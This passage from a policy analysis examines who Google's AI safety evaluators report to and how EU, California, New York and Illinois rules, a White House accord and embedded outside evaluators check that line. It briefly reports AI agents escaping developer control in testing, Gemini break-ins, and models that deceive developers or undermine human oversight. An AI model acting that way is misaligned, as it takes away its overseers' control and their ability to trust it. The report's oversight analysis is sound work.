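| NASA | NASA, after an official inquiry | Lost spacecraft and damage found in flight | NASA's leaders and Congress |
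| Boeing | Boeing, with later pressure from Congress | Crashes, defects and failed inspections | The FAA |
| Google's evaluators | Google | Some accidents and misuse, if someone discloses them | Mainly Google, apart from new audit and reporting duties |

Unlike the organizations in the other older cases, NASA largely supervised its own flights. Even so, it could not hide the loss of a shuttle, and the inquiry could publish the internal discussions that came before it. A certifier at Boeing can tell a manager that the FAA will not accept an unsafe aircraft, whereas an evaluator at Google usually has to appeal to Google's own rules.

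Outside regulators can compare what a company promised with what inspectors found, and they can return after the publicity has faded. Without such checks, a new reporting line depends on the managers who created it. But regulators do not solve the problem by themselves, as the FAA's failures at Boeing show.

The lack of countable failures is harder to fix. Economists could follow dozens of banks through a crisis and compare thousands of share ratings with later prices, but the few major AI models that come out each year are too few for comparisons on that scale. Years without a biological attack would be as weak a test of Google's evaluators as 22 safe flights were of NASA's reforms. Less serious events, such as break-ins during tests, happen more often and could be more informative. But a company that tests more thoroughly or monitors its agents more closely will find more of them, so a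 rising count could mean its safety staff are doing a better job.

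## Laws and agreements that fix who answers for AI safety

Boeing's certifying engineers have a single regulator to turn to, but Google's evaluators do not. Google does have legal duties in Europe and California that apply whichever department the evaluators work in, and it has signed a voluntary accord at the White House. None of these would have prevented the planned transfer of September 2026, but they differ in the conditions they attach to such a move and in whether anyone outside Google would hear about it.

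### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a very large scale. The European Commission appointed independent experts to spell out how companies can meet these duties. Their *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the commitments on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Kent Walker, Google's head of Global Affairs, announced in a July 2025 post that the company would sign.

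The code requires signatories to define who is responsible for severe risks at every level of the company. It treats a large company as compliant if the work is divided among four roles. A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company handles the risks. The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates. A different executive, who must not also run research or product development, supports and monitors the process. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, checks that the whole system works.

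Google could use this division to defend the transfer, though it doesn't seem to have done so in public. The transfer moves the testers from the executive who builds Gemini to one who builds no products, which is closer to the separation that Samwald and colleagues recommend. But their rule protects the monitoring executive only from pressure to ship products, and doesn't stop the same person from running the company's lobbying.

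The code is also relevant to the staff's main worry, because signatories must give the people responsible for severe risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. If the weapons testers could no longer follow Gemini's development after the move, Google could be in breach even though the move itself was allowed. The code also describes a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions and have enough independence to assess risks without bias. A regulator would find it much harder to prove that a company lacked such a culture than that it had withheld computing power.

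Signatories describe these arrangements in a safety framework they give to the Commission's AI Office. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the code, has separate headings for responsibilities, resources and risk culture. Google's published framework has only three sentences on governance, so the AI Office has probably received a more detailed version. If the transfer changed who was responsible for severe risks, Google would have to update the framework it gives the AI Office. The public might never see the change, because the code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

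The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a month before the planned transfer. It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission could ask Google how evaluators in another department get access to Gemini, though nothing public suggests that it has.

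### California's SB 53

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out the rest. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

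Google did not specify in its framework where the weapons testers work or which body accepts the remaining risk, so it could move the testers without revising the framework. If the framework had placed them in DeepMind, Google would probably have had to explain the transfer publicly. The penalties encourage this vagueness. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own framework, so making more specific promises increases its risk of breaking the law.

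SB 53 also requires a summary of a new model's risk assessments by the time the model is released. Google published its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon 13 days after it first gave the model to cyber defenders. The law does not count access given mainly for evaluation as a release, so whether the report was late depends partly on what the defenders were doing with the model.

Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. This rule gives Global Affairs a reason to be careful about what it tells lawmakers. It doesn't apply to a memo that a manager softens before it reaches Pichai, unless the softened version ends up in a public statement.

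The law's protection for staff is more useful to the evaluators. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include the weapons testers if California law applies to them, but it may not apply to the many DeepMind staff who work in London. An employer can't use a contract or a threat of retaliation to stop covered employees from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

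A large developer must also let these employees report a danger anonymously inside the company. It has to share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone a report accuses. A tester in Global Affairs could use this route to warn them without going through the reporting line, including the head of the department.

But the law's list of people an employee may tell leaves out journalists and outside evaluators. That matters in cases like the dismissals at OpenAI, where two of the three researchers believe they lost their jobs over contact with evaluators. The law also defines catastrophe narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a weapon, a crime a model commits without human control, or a model that escapes control. Lawful activity of the federal government doesn't count, so the law would do little to protect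 a tester who objected to the Pentagon's lawful use of Gemini.

The duty to report incidents has similar limits. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but a loss of control generally counts only if it kills or injures someone, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The Gemini break-ins of May 2026 may have fallen outside this definition, in which case SB 53 did not require Google to report them.

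The state's case against OpenAI suggests how much goes unreported. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53, so the new law's penalties remain largely untested.

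### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely resembles SB 53, but fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act doesn't protect whistleblowers. For Google's evaluators, the act adds little to what California already requires.

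Illinois goes further with a law that also takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the framework. No other American law comes as close to covering reporting lines. An auditor could ask who sets Helen King's budget and whether she has a seat on the Launch Review forum. But the law doesn't define "internal controls", so a less thorough auditor could accept a list of job titles.

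Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The company must publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report. It decides what to redact, within limits, and the law gives state officials no explicit right to see the full version. If Google redacts a criticism as a trade secret, officials may therefore know no more about it than the public does.

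| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires after a transfer | Who would learn of the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| European code | In force for signatories, with enforcement since August | Clear responsibilities and enough resources | Probably the AI Office |
| SB 53 | In force | The company must still follow its framework | The public, if the framework has to change |
| RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 |
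| Illinois law | Starts in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Senior staff with enough power to satisfy an auditor | The auditor, and perhaps readers of the redacted report |

Congress could still change this by passing a law that overrides SB 53. Two members have circulated a draft bill under which the federal government would license independent auditors.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, about four weeks after the planned transfer, Sundar Pichai, on behalf of Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as did the leaders of Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord imposes no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

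The one-page accord describes four layers of control, according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. They "empower" an internal team to make sure this monitoring works and problems are fixed. They hire an independent auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the auditors and from the teams that run the controls.

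The fourth layer would matter most to the AI Responsibility team. If King reported to a committee of Alphabet's directors, the head of Global Affairs could not stop a warning from reaching them. The AGI Futures Council would not qualify, because it includes managers. It is unclear which committee Google will use, or whether Google counts King's team as the one it has promised to empower.

The accord doesn't say where that team should sit or what powers it should have, so a company could meet its commitment by giving the job to almost anyone. The accord also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Since the accord, the president has set up a federal "Super Intelligence Force", whose report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due in early February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility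 Accord* (2026).

### Evaluators from outside the company

Two of the companies have promised more than the accord requires. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab but for another organisation. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. More than 100 researchers and other specialists then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depended on their findings.

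Editorial control soon became the main dispute. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this was not true of all its talks. It said evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

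Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

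Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but thought these terms fell short of what Altman promised. OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo's team speaks to and can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If an employee not on the approved list contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. A safety researcher said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to an NPR report carried by HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to meet other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

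Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so. Readers would then know that information was missing, which they usually can't tell from a company's own safety report.

Google does not appear to have made a similar pledge. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter cites a post by Demis Hassabis as one of the industry's calls for embedded evaluators, but he no longer runs DeepMind. The accord requires Google to have only an outside auditor or evaluator, who might work from documents without entering the lab.

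### What outsiders need from insiders

If outsiders could test Gemini as freely as Google's own staff, it would matter less whom those staff reported to. A manager who reported a 2% risk to Pichai as 1% would have to worry that METR or another outside evaluator might publish the higher figure. No one at Google could threaten an outside evaluator's promotion, although the company could decline to invite the organisation back.

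Much outside review currently starts from insiders' work. Transluce is reviewing tests that OpenAI designed, and an Illinois auditor will compare a company's conduct with a framework the company wrote. Either reviewer might notice that a warning had been softened if someone kept the early draft, but neither would find a warning that nobody wrote down. If the move to Global Affairs leads Google's evaluators to record less, it will weaken outside checks too.

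METR depends less on insiders' work because it can set its own priorities and run its own experiments within the training run OpenAI has chosen. But outsiders also need time. Mother Jones reported that two METR staff and a researcher from another organisation had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

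Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release after reading an outside evaluator's report, but Google has no known equivalent.

Outside checks also cover the two halves of the AI Responsibility team unequally, and the researchers who study chatbot users gain much less from them than the weapons testers do. The European code, the American laws and the accord all address biological and chemical weapons. The European code also covers harmful manipulation, but SB 53's definition of catastrophe leaves out loneliness and emotional dependence, and the accord does not mention them.
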